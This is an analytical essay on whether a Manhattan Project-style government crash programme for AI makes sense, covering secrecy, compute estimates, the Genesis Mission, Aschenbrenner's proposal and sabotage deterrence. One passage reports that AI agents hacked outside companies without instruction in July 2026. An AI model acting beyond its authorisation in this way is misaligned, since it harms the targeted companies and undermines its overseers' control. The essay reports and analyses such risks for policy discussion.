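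The workers who poured concrete at Hanford had little to reveal, so secrecy depended more on how many people understood the design and whether any of them wanted to share it. Ord names three spies who worked at Los Alamos: Hall, the physicist Klaus Fuchs and the machinist David Greenglass. Counting only these three, about one in a thousand people there was a spy.

Suppose each of *n* informed people has the same chance *p* of leaking, independently of the others. The chance that at least one leaks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a thousand, that chance is about 95% for 3,000 people, 10% for 100 and 1% for ten. A small group would be much safer by this calculation, but the assumptions understate its risk. A foreign intelligence service would concentrate on a small, important group instead of approaching people at random, and a member of that group would probably know more of the design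 than most people at Los Alamos did.

The technical staff at OpenAI and Anthropic all know they are working on AI, but far fewer need to know the details of a new training method or how capable an unreleased model is. That number could fall as AI agents do more of the work. The valuable shares that keep people at Anthropic also discourage them from taking what they know to a rival. An AI company could therefore keep an important advance to a small group, at least for a while.

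A project with a small staff would still need just as much hardware. Few suppliers sell the chips, and training a frontier model takes enough electricity for the local power company to notice. New data centres are also visible from the air. A government starting from nothing would find it hard to hide such a project, just as Groves could not stop congressmen from noticing how many resources his was using.

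Existing companies have the buildings, power and chips, and can train a new model in the same data centres that serve customers. Outsiders can see that a company has enough hardware for a very large training run, but not whether it is doing one or what the resulting model can do. Hanford's neighbours could likewise see an enormous plant without knowing that it made plutonium.

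## When more money and people shorten the time

Heavy spending brings a technology sooner only once people know what to spend the money on. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, call this stage a "runway". By then, researchers have made the key theoretical breakthroughs and defined the remaining problems well enough for a massively funded engineering project to develop the technology in a few years. Work on the atomic bomb had reached this stage by 1942.

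Levin and Maas use 1932 as an example of spending too early. The bomb programme took about 0.4% of American GDP at its peak. They think that if the government had spent ten or even a hundred times that share on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still have had no bomb by 1935. Nobody had discovered fission yet, so no official could have known to order a plant for separating uranium.

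Between 1932 and 1942 the problem's surface area grew. The term comes from earlier work and means how far a problem divides into parts that people can work on at once. When the surface area is large, a government can speed up progress by paying for a team to work on each part. Hiring more people does little when it is small, because progress then depends on a chain of ideas, each of which has to wait for the one before.

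### The steps to a bomb

Ord drew a diagram of everything an atomic bomb required. Some parts needed all of their components, and others needed only one of several. The table shows the diagram's structure.

| Part | Components | How many it needed |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Basic concepts; major political commitment; bomb development | All |
| Basic concepts | Fission; the chain reaction | All |
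| Bomb development | A uranium-235 bomb; a plutonium bomb | Either |
| Uranium-235 bomb | The idea of using fast neutrons; a supply of uranium-235; a gun design | All |
| Supply of uranium-235 | Natural uranium; a way to separate it | All |
| Ways to separate it | Centrifuge; electromagnetic; gaseous diffusion; thermal diffusion | One, though thermal diffusion could not do the whole job |
| Plutonium bomb | The idea of it; a supply of plutonium; an implosion design | All |
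| Supply of plutonium | An efficient reactor layout; a graphite or heavy-water design; a working reactor; chemical separation | All, with either type of reactor |

The diagram doesn't show the order of the steps. For example, every country in the race began designing reactors before it thought of a plutonium bomb.

Ord graded each step mainly by how long it took and how many national programmes failed at it. His top grade covers both many years of scientific enquiry around the world and the largest industrial project ever undertaken, so two steps with the same grade could need very different mixes of what he calls insight and grind. Insight is sudden progress by highly talented people, and grind is steady progress that money and less skilled labour can buy. Most steps need some of each.

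Separating uranium was mostly laborious work once there was a working method. Each bomb took about ten tonnes of natural uranium, from which the plants had to extract the 0.7% that was useful. Finding the right reactor layout depended almost entirely on insight. Szilard needed almost no money to think of the lattice, but Soviet physicists considered only even mixtures of uranium and moderator (the material that slows the neutrons), and concluded in 1940 that a reactor would need enriched uranium. The Germans mostly tried layers and did not build a lattice until February 1945. It came close to a self-sustaining reaction a few weeks before Allied troops arrived. A bigger budget would not by itself have given either team the right layout.

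### Paying for several routes at once

When any one of several components would do, the Manhattan Project could pay for more than one and use whichever worked. If two independent options each have an even chance of working in time, the chance that at least one does is three in four. A third such option raises it to seven in eight. Each extra option costs about as much as the one before but raises the chance of success by less. A project with a deadline may accept that, while one without a deadline could try the most promising option first and turn to another only if it failed.

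The electromagnetic and gaseous diffusion plants each took about a quarter of the budget. The electromagnetic method adapted an existing instrument, the mass spectrometer, which made it the easiest to get working but the most expensive per unit of enrichment. Building the plant accounted for 89% of the cost of gaseous diffusion, so Groves had to commit most of the money before he could be sure of the result.

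The Manhattan Project paid for both a uranium bomb and a plutonium implosion bomb, and the first of each was ready within three days of the other. In hindsight, cancelling the uranium bomb would have saved more than half the project's money and delayed it by only days, but nobody could have known that while implosion might still have failed.

Even so, the project missed the best way to separate uranium, the centrifuge, which it abandoned after running into practical problems. After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States got centrifuges working with fairly minor changes, and they proved about 50 times more efficient than the other methods. Ord thinks the wartime teams settled on a basic design too quickly and then only adjusted it. A few people rethinking that design might have saved more time than another factory could.

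### Science, engineering and implosion

Some critics argue that the Manhattan Project is a poor model for scientific work because it involved so little research. The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar, in Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project*, quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos, as calling the project "not really science" but "mostly engineering". Physicists had the essentials of the theory by the summer of 1942, and after that the biggest obstacle was separating uranium. Jogalekar argues that a project to map the brain is more like the work on atoms and nuclei that small groups did in the 1930s, long before anyone could plan a bomb.

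In 2019, Martin and Halina made the same objection about AI in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*. The bomb's builders started from about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics, whereas nobody understands the principles behind intelligence, biological or artificial. The builders also had a clear question and could tell when they had answered it. AI researchers could set equally clear goals by choosing narrow tasks such as chess or recognising faces, but they would then have many separate projects and no single goal for a crash programme to pursue.

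Implosion shows how much the project could depend on a few scientists, even though only about 8% of its budget went on scientific work. That small share seems to support the critics, but scientists were paid little for how scarce they were. A plutonium gun would not work because the plutonium contained a heavier form of the element that was practically impossible to remove. Implosion got round this problem, but only if the explosive charges acted as lenses that focused the blast evenly on the centre. Ord thinks the bomb probably would not have been ready in time without the mathematician John von Neumann, the physicist Edward Teller and the chemist George Kistiakowsky.

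Jogalekar's article in Scientific American also credits von Neumann and Kistiakowsky, but it treats most of the work on the lenses as precision engineering. Some engineering problems need rare talent and not just grind, so calling the work engineering doesn't make Kistiakowsky any easier to replace.

Implosion also shows that a project can succeed even when the science it starts from has a gap. The plan for a plutonium gun was wrong, and the project recovered because somebody had already thought of implosion and because the uranium bomb did not need it. Ord suspects that if the scientists had foreseen the problem, they might have given up on plutonium. The critics are right that the basic science has to come first, but it only has to be complete enough for people with money and several possible approaches to work around the gaps.

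### A billion dollars too early

The American government has already tried to advance AI in roughly this way. Between 1983 and 1993, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, spent just over $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative. According to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), the initiative's founder, Robert Kahn, believed that chips, computer design and AI software were all ready for large advances. He thought that developing them together might produce machines that could see, hear, speak and think like a person.

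Kahn drew the plan as a pyramid, with chips and research facilities near the bottom and machine intelligence at the top. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, wanted products he could sell to Congress and the armed forces, so he added a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and battle-planning software for the Navy.

The layers of the pyramid depended on one another, and two important parts of the AI layer did not work. Researchers could not combine the various abilities of expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, in a single general-purpose system. Nor could any vision program reliably turn millions of data points into a coherent picture of what was in front of a vehicle. DARPA cancelled both the vehicle and the pilot's assistant. Money could speed up work on the parts that people knew how to make, but it could not make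 up for the missing ones.

Other parts of the initiative did well. Speech recognition and language programs met or exceeded the goals set in 1983, and the Navy got two useful planning systems. A program for loading military supplies was reportedly useful enough in the 1991 Gulf War to justify all the initiative's spending on AI. John Alic, who reviewed the book in "Computer technology" in *Issues in Science and Technology*, thinks calling the initiative a failure would be misleading because its aims were so varied and military technology takes so long to reach the field. But it did not produce machine intelligence, and Levin and Maas conclude that DARPA wrongly thought it was on a runway.

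The initiative is weaker evidence about crash programmes than it looks. It cost about $100 million a year, less than 0.003% of American GDP. As a share of the economy, that was less than a hundredth of the bomb programme at its peak. It also had budget cuts in 1986 and 1987, and its managers tried at least eight ways of running it. Still, Roland and Shiman find that it progressed where the technology allowed, which more money would probably not have changed much. They also mention an approach that modelled computers on the brain's network of neurons. It influenced the initiative in the late 1980s and then lost favour, though a related idea, the artificial neural network, is the basis of today's AI. As with centrifuges, researchers had a promising method available but did not know how promising it was.

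### Is AI on a runway?

Levin and Maas considered three possibilities in 2020. They thought the most likely was that AI would reach a runway but had not yet done so, because researchers still had to discover some basic elements of human-level thought. The second was that AI was already on a runway, and companies could reach AGI by giving models like GPT-3 more parameters, data and compute. The third was that there would never be a runway, because one cheap discovery could suddenly turn existing hardware into AGI. In that case, a budget on the scale of the Manhattan Project would have made little difference.

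They doubted this last possibility because the bomb, the moon landing, the Human Genome Project and CERN's Large Hadron Collider all required large-scale engineering. But this list can't show which kind of technology AGI will be, because it includes only projects famous for being big and leaves out technologies that came from one cheap idea.

They inferred from people's behaviour that AI was not yet on a runway. Almost no leading laboratory claimed to have a full plan for AGI, and there were no credible rumours of a secret government project. Training GPT-3 had cost an estimated $12 million. No AI laboratory had even multibillion-dollar yearly funding, though five technology companies had research budgets above $10 billion. They reasoned that if a laboratory could have made a convincing case that AGI was within reach, somebody would have given it far more money.

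In 2020 Levin and Maas put a Manhattan-sized effort at about $80 billion a year and thought it effectively beyond private means. Private spending has since reached that scale. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. At close to $40 billion a year, that is half of Levin and Maas's figure, and the four largest cloud companies together spend about nine times as much.

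This does not prove that AI is on a runway. In 2020 the lack of money suggested that few investors thought AGI was close. In 2026 investors have another reason to spend, because OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $100 billion a year. An investor can back a data centre because businesses want programming assistants, without believing in AGI.

Levin and Maas also proposed several technical signs of a runway, and AI shows some of them. Much of its progress comes from buying hardware, companies can try many ideas at once, and small experiments give results quickly. AI also has part of what they call a production function, which describes how much performance a given amount of compute or data will produce. Developers can forecast fairly well how much better a larger model will predict text, but not which tasks it will be able to do. The field still lacks an agreed list of problems whose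 solutions would together produce AGI.

How much that matters depends on whether builders need a theory of intelligence. Martin and Halina thought a crash programme without one would be a much riskier investment. Since then, companies have made models far more capable without settling the theory. METR's time horizon rose from minutes with GPT-4 to hours with the best models of 2025 and 2026. The gains came from better training methods as well as more compute, and larger budgets let developers try more of those methods too.

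However, METR's results from November 2026 show that models still do much worse on work that needs judgement. More of the same spending may not fix that if nobody knows how to score such work well enough to train on it. More money and people therefore seem to shorten the time AI needs to master tasks whose results a computer can check. It is still unclear whether they would do the same for AGI, which also has to handle tasks a computer can't check.

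### What a national project could buy

In July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated how large a training run an American national project could run. They assumed the government would pool private companies' computing capacity and spend $244 billion a year. That is 0.8% of GDP, which matches Apollo's peak share and is twice the Manhattan Project's. Levin and Maas put Apollo's share at 0.4%, the same as the Manhattan Project's, perhaps because they counted only the moon programme.

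The calculation starts with three years of spending, 80% of it on hardware. A dollar spent on Nvidia's H100 chips bought about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second, and Berg and Ho assumed that this would improve by 30% a year. They then ran all the chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40% of their theoretical speed. Finally they doubled the result, because the chips work twice as fast with less precise numbers:

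0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

They made a second estimate from the trend in Nvidia's sales. By the end of 2027, American buyers would own the equivalent of about 27 million H100s, enough for around 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. Their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP lies between the two estimates. It is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, and 500 times that used for the largest model when they wrote.

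The power estimate is shakier. At full load, 27 million H100s and their cooling would draw about 38 gigawatts. Berg and Ho got 7.4 gigawatts, still more than New York City's average use, by assuming that newer chips would need less energy for the same work and that utilisation would be 40%. But a chip doing 40% of its maximum arithmetic can draw much more than 40% of its maximum power, because moving data also takes energy. If they scaled the power down in proportion to utilisation, the project could need as much as 18 gigawatts. They expected the power to come from gas plants that companies already planned to install in 2027, with the government using its emergency powers to put the project's orders first. Those plants would supply 8.8 gigawatts, which is enough for their estimate but not for 18 gigawatts.

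This plan would gain about two years, about half of it from pooling chips. Berg and Ho point out that their budget is in line with what American buyers would spend on AI hardware anyway. Putting that hardware under one organisation would give the largest project four or five times as much compute, which they think would bring progress in scaling forward by about a year. While pooled, the chips could not serve customers or test rival ideas.

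Private spending has since overtaken their budget. At $244 billion a year, that budget comes to $732 billion over three years, almost exactly what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend in 2026 alone. Goldman Sachs, using a narrower measure, estimates that AI investment inside the United States this year is 2.4 times the project's yearly budget. The private total covers much besides training and is divided among competitors, so it doesn't mean that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is under way.

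Chip production has grown quickly too. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Broadcom alone would ship 27 million in under three and a half years. Before Berg and Ho wrote, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* had already projected enough chips for a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030 without a national project, with a range of 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰. If these figures hold, a government programme would be at most a few years ahead of what companies would do anyway.

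### Steps that have to wait for one another

A government with 27 million chips would still have to test its methods on smaller models before starting its largest training run. Methods that work on a small model can fail on a much bigger one, so developers try them at sizes in between and fix problems at each step. Berg and Ho think these tests may help explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train and needed far more human effort than expected. The project they describe would have to go through several rounds of this testing in under three years.

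The training run is also partly sequential, because each adjustment of the weights starts from the result of the previous one. Extra chips can process more text for each adjustment, but beyond a certain point the benefit shrinks, and the model still needs many adjustments in order. Epoch AI finds that the time companies spend training frontier models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. It sees economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months, since better chips and methods keep appearing and a company that starts later can finish with a better model. Runs may reach this limit in about 2027. Longer training has supplied roughly a third of the growth in scale since 2018, so once runs stop getting longer, companies would need even more chips to keep up the pace.

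Larger data centres also take longer to plan and build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) forecast that each further tenfold increase in compute would lengthen the time between starting a project and releasing a product. Investors unsure of their returns would also pause after each increase to see whether customers paid. A government could skip that pause, as Groves did, but it would still have to wait for the buildings and the power. The slowdown had not clearly arrived by October 2026, when Epoch AI found that new AI computing capacity worldwide was still doubling every nine months.

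Research ideas were the hardest thing to buy in the 1940s, because no country could quickly find many more elite physicists. AI may change this if models become good enough to do the research themselves, since whoever has more chips could then run more researchers. The main objection is that researchers, human or automated, have to test their ideas, and large experiments would compete for the same chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers this one of the strongest objections to the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself without more hardware. The paper, which calls itself a rough note, concludes that there is a good chance a shortage of chips would not stop such progress. If so, a crash programme could buy some of the talent that Groves had to find, but only after somebody had built an AI that could do the research.

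## The argument for a government crash programme

Several people have called for a Manhattan Project for AI since 2024, and the Trump administration compares one of its own programmes to the original. Groves had a single goal, a large budget, the power to give orders and a wartime deadline. The American AI proposals lack most of these.

### Who has asked for one

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay. Its chapter *IV. The Project* predicts that the American government will take charge of building superintelligence (AI much smarter than people). The leading companies would "voluntarily" merge, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. Aschenbrenner expects this to be under way between late 2026 and 2028, probably through defence contracts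 or a joint venture rather than outright nationalisation. He presents his main claim as a prediction, but he also thinks the project is the only sane option. He has a financial interest in AI spending because he runs an AI-focused hedge fund, which Fortune (2025) put at $1.5 billion.

Part of his forecast has come true. He thought a frightening demonstration, such as AI hacking critical systems by itself, would alarm Washington around 2026 or 2027. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked outside companies without being told to. Townhall's opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of AI companies then signed a letter asking the industry to slow down, and that the companies promised Trump they would let outside evaluators into their laboratories. But nobody merged the companies or put an official in charge of them.

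The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made an AGI project the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*. All 12 commissioners approved the report. They asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, with multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted AI equipment to get a DX rating, the top priority for defence orders, which suppliers must fill before any others. This is similar to the priority Groves obtained for his materials. The report set no deadline. It also included no specific funding plans, as Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* points out.

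Its definition of AGI is also unclear. It begins with systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, then adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A project could reach the first level and still be far from the second, so Congress would not know when the project it funded had succeeded.

In early 2025 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the global AI race a "new Manhattan Project", according to Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025). His department was given an AI programme that November.

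### The Genesis Mission

Trump's executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. Darío Gil, a former IBM research director, heads the effort and oversees 17 national laboratories and 40,000 scientists, according to El País' *Darío Gil, el español al frente del mayor programa científico de Trump* (2026).

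In FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, Gil complains that people overlook that Genesis is AI "for science, for engineering". The programme does not aim to build AGI. The order set a mid-2026 deadline for demonstrating a shared platform of data, computing and AI tools, which officials have since unveiled. In July the department chose its first 278 projects, 168 of them led by universities and 87 by national laboratories, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*. In one project, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are looking for ways to separate rare-earth elements. Los Alamos leads seven projects, including one on nuclear fuel. Another part of Genesis will use AI to speed up the design and testing of nuclear weapons components, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit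 More Than $5B for Genesis Mission*.

The order gave Genesis no defined budget, as Scientific American noted when Trump signed it. A year later, FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reported that about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion and companies another $2.5 billion, mostly in computing and access to models. Gil nonetheless said, "We are limited by funding." The White House had asked Congress for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in 2027. Both chambers refused, and a Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work.

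Even if the agencies and companies spent their whole $7.5 billion in one year, that would be only about 6% of the $128 billion needed to match the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spend $7.5 billion in under four days. It is also unclear how much of the agencies' money is new. Liu (2026) reports in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that the administration has also proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. That cut would be nearly as large as the agencies' total commitment to Genesis. Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds, as Zhang (2026) notes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

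| | Goal | Money | Who is in charge | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | A usable atomic bomb | About $1.8 billion, at its peak 0.4% of GDP a year | Groves, with priority over most other orders | Before the war ended |
| Aschenbrenner's project | Superintelligence | "Trillions" | The government, in a form he leaves open | Under way by 2028 |
| The Commission's project | AGI, with an unclear definition | No sum | The executive branch, through contracts | None |
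| Wright's remark | None | None | Nobody | None |
| Genesis Mission | Twice the research productivity | Over $5 billion from agencies, $2.5 billion from companies | Gil, who has no power over AI companies | About 2035 |

Under the Townhall column's proposal, Genesis would have a single goal, curing cancer, and a much earlier deadline, the end of Trump's term in January 2029. But cancer is many diseases, and nobody has a list of the remaining steps that more money could finish by then.

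Two proposals from Senator Bernie Sanders would give the government more control over AI companies than Genesis does, without a crash programme. In June 2026 he was preparing a bill to give the public half the stock of the largest AI companies, with voting rights and board seats, according to PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes*. In September he and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence and pausing work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. That bill has little chance in Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

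### What the argument needs

The case for a crash programme rests on four claims:

- Advanced AI would give whoever had it a decisive advantage.
- It is near enough for a big push to bring it sooner.
- A state can do things for it that companies can't.
- The country that got it first would keep its advantage long enough to use it.

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war, and that the whole American arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. But he also expects replacing it to take years, so a rival a few months behind might catch up before many of the new weapons were built. His best reply is that some attacks need only software. The hacking in July 2026 showed that AI agents can break into companies by themselves, though that is a long way from disabling another country's armed forces. He also worries about swarms of stealthy drones that could destroy nuclear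 weapons before anyone launched them, but building the drones would take time too.

More money might not bring AGI sooner, and a crash programme also has to start at the right time. If superintelligence is a year away, companies may build it before the government has merged their laboratories. Aschenbrenner himself thinks officials would need a couple of years to prepare. If superintelligence is decades away, the government could waste money by starting too early, as DARPA did in the 1980s. Supporters can answer that Roosevelt didn't know how long the bomb would take either, and that a government afraid of coming second may reasonably take that risk. That answer depends on a rival being close, which needs separate evidence.

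Keeping the advantage would be difficult because open-weight models are only about four months behind on average and a thief could copy a model's weights. Aschenbrenner accepts this, and thinks China could steal everything under the companies' present security. He still thinks a well-guarded project could stay ahead, for two reasons. First, he expects AI to do AI research itself and make a decade of progress in a year, so a lead of a few months would quickly grow. Second, the United States would use diplomacy, sharing the peaceful benefits with countries that gave up building superintelligence.

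The first reason matters most, because a country that expected to catch up in a few months would have little reason to accept the offer. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, find evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research but are less sure how much this automation will speed up AI development. If the speed-up is small, a four-month lead will still be about four months when the project is finished.

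### What only a state could add

The need for funding was once a good reason to involve the government. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* notes that Stargate, a private data-centre venture, had attracted commitments of about $100 billion a year, roughly the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project at its peak. Private AI investment has since grown well beyond that, so even Aschenbrenner's "trillions" no longer obviously require funding from Congress.

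A state could still make competitors pool their chips, which Berg and Ho think would save about a year. But companies now try different methods at their own expense, much as Groves paid for two bomb designs. A merged project would have to keep rival teams to preserve that variety, and its managers would be under pressure to cut whichever team looked weaker.

The government could also give AI companies priority for electrical equipment. A DX rating would move their turbine orders ahead of other customers', but factories would not produce any extra turbines at first. Power companies would have to wait longer, which people might accept less readily in peacetime than they did in 1943.

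Security is the best reason for involving the state. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories, though it also concludes, after a year's work on the question, that a national project would be hard to set up. Aschenbrenner wants strict vetting, constant monitoring, guarded data centres and limits on researchers' freedom to leave. Los Alamos was guarded too, and spies still worked there. A model's weights may be easier to protect than a bomb design, because the file is enormous and guards can limit how much data leaves a building. But people could still remember the ideas behind the model and pass them on.

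Aschenbrenner's argument about security supports only government help with security. Intelligence agencies could help guard companies' data centres while the companies went on building models. Aschenbrenner thinks security alone is enough to make a government project necessary, but he needs his other claims, about safety and who should give the orders, to show that officials should run the research.

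The government's expertise is also in doubt. The column in Mint argues that the wartime government understood exactly what science it was paying for. Today companies have most of the knowledge and equipment. Gil has pointed to a gap in the government's own AI supercomputing, and Genesis depends on machines owned by firms such as Microsoft and Google, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). Aschenbrenner expects the government to be late and clumsy, but says it was in 1939 too, when Fermi waited months for $6,000, and the bomb still got built. That shows a government can recover from a slow start, but Groves had more than two years of war left to do it.

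### Would rivals sabotage it?

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, objects that a crash programme could provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Hendrycks works on AI safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed the data-labelling company Scale AI. They argue that a rival government that saw the United States racing for superintelligence would expect the Americans either to succeed and dominate it permanently, or to lose control of their AI, in which case everyone might die. According to Semafor, they write that the Commission's plan assumes rivals will "acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide".

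"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that rivals would use cyberattacks or sabotage to disable a government crash programme to build superintelligence. Every country could do this to every other, so none could get far ahead. The paper calls this stalemate Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that two nuclear powers won't attack each other because each could destroy the other in return. It concludes that countries should avoid racing for superintelligence, just as they don't seek a monopoly on nuclear weapons.

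The objection depends on whether a rival would think an attack on the project worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance, in the rival's view, that the project will succeed if nobody interferes, and *s* the chance that an attack would stop it. Let *L* be the rival's loss if the project succeeds, and *C* its loss from attacking, including from retaliation. Attacking is worthwhile when *s* × *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. If *L* is 20 times *C*, *s* × *p* only has to exceed 5%. A rival that gave the project a 20% chance of success, and its own attack a 30% chance of stopping it, would then have reason to attack, because *s* × *p* would be 6%.

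Supporters of a crash programme say that superintelligence would be decisive and is close, in other words that *L* and *p* are high. The more convincing they are, the more reason a rival has to attack. The remaining options are to make an attack less likely to work and worse for the attacker. Aschenbrenner expects that the government will have to defend its data centres against sabotage and even outright attack.

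Experts at RAND, the American research organisation, replied that the stalemate rests on "optimistic assumptions". Cloud computing spreads the work over many places, so a rival may have no central site to disable. Countries also struggled to track their opponents' progress on nuclear weapons, and AI software will be harder to monitor. Both points make sabotage less reliable. But a rival that can't tell how close the project is to success may attack early to be safe.

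Each side has some historical support. The Allies sabotaged the German bomb programme, although they were already at war with Germany, and the Soviet Union responded to the Manhattan Project by copying it.

Supporters could also argue, with some justification, that private companies create the same danger, since a rival that fears superintelligence has as much reason to sabotage OpenAI as a federal laboratory. But a government can more plausibly deny that it is trying to dominate anyone when a company is selling programming assistants than when a national project has the declared aim of "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Foreign governments also have grounds to fear a loss of control. In November 2026 Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people might lose control of a superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

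### Who could check on it?

A secret project would also be harder for outsiders to examine. In 2026, AI companies agreed to let in outside evaluators, METR published the results of its investigation at Anthropic, and employees signed a public letter. Evaluators with security clearances could work inside a government project, but they could publish much less. Researchers under constant monitoring would have more reason to keep their doubts to themselves.

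Supporters can reply that private control is not very open either. METR had to redact much of its report, and companies keep their strongest models to themselves for months. The historian Adam Tooze observes in an October 2026 column, published in Arabic by the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, that the main figures in AI are businessmen with huge conflicts of interest, whereas those in the bomb programme were scientists, soldiers and officials. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for a slower pace, people immediately suspected them of protecting their own position.

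Aschenbrenner thinks the government shouldn't hide the project from Congress this time, and suggests that the Senate confirm its key officials. He trusts courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders to restrain a government with superintelligence, because they already restrain one with nuclear weapons. But he fears that a company head could use superintelligence to overthrow the government.

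His own reasoning weakens this defence. He notes that such a company head wouldn't need employees to cooperate, because AI would have replaced most of them. If AI systems could also do the work of soldiers, there would be fewer people to refuse a president's illegal order. A government project might still be safer than a private one, but the argument would have to rest on courts and legislatures being able to act fast enough.

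### A crash programme for safety

The government could instead aim a crash programme at making AI safe, which would avoid some of the objections. The programme could publish most of its results, so outsiders could check them and rivals would gain more from reading them than from sabotaging the work.

A crash programme's goal would be harder to define than the Manhattan Project's. Safety researchers would have to show that an AI more capable than they are won't do something disastrous in situations they have never tested, and good behaviour in tests doesn't prove that. Aschenbrenner imagines officials having to decide whether to delay a training run by three months because the safety measurements look ambiguous. More staff and chips would produce more measurements, but officials would still have to agree on which results were good enough.

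Some parts of the problem are much better defined than others. Fist and colleagues want the government to speed up the development of technology to verify AI agreements between countries that don't trust each other, and to help society withstand disruption from AI. Protecting models' weights from theft is a similar task. Officials could hire people to try to cheat the verification system or steal the weights, then count how often they succeeded. Money could speed up this kind of work, because teams could try several designs at once and compare the results.

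Even so, Fist and colleagues look for measures that cost little, or would be useful even if automated AI research turned out not to be dangerous. They are not proposing a crash programme like the Manhattan Project, which accepts a good deal of waste to save time. For the central problem of controlling an AI smarter than its makers, the government would do better to fund many small teams until one of them had a method the others could test. The teams would need access to recent models. Open-weight models are recent enough for much of the work, but the teams would need the companies' help to study dangers that appear only in the strongest models.

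## The argument from racing a rival, and whether the builders could hold back

Many of the physicists who built the atomic bomb hated the thought of such a weapon, but far less than the thought of Hitler having the only one. People who want the United States to build advanced AI quickly often reason the same way about China. They argue that a dangerous rival is working on the technology, that it may succeed first, and that the best protection is to build faster. Someone can accept the first two premises and reject the third, because a government could also spy on its rival, sabotage the rival's work or negotiate limits. The premises may also be true when a project starts but stop being true before it ends.

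### The German bomb

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls made the argument to the British government in 1940. They pointed out that no shelter would protect people on a large scale, so the best reply to a German bomb was the threat to use one in return. They wanted production to start as soon as possible, even if Britain never meant to attack with the weapon. Frisch later explained that he had kept pursuing the idea because it was fairly obvious, and some German scientists had very probably had it too.

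According to Ord, the German war office started a secret nuclear project in the spring of 1939. By July 1940 German physicists understood that plutonium might make a bomb, and in April 1942 their experimental reactor began producing more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before an American one did. Germany also had enough industry, since it spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. It mainly lacked exceptional scientists. About half the German nuclear physicists cited in the literature before 1933 had emigrated, and some were working for the Allies.

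In June 1942 Germany decided against a full bomb programme. Its officials and physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the armaments industry needed the workers and materials. Small reactor experiments continued. Groves took over the Manhattan Project three months after the decision, so the American crash programme began just after Germany had dropped out of the race.

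The Allies were slow to find this out. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) dates the discovery to the summer of 1943, when British atomic scientists learned that Germany would not get a bomb. They seem to have made no great effort to tell the Americans, who did not accept what they heard. Ord finds it puzzling that the Allies spied so little on a programme they greatly feared, especially as they went to great lengths to sabotage its heavy water supply. American agents raced ahead of the troops to look for the German laboratories, but only after the Allies had landed in Italy and France.

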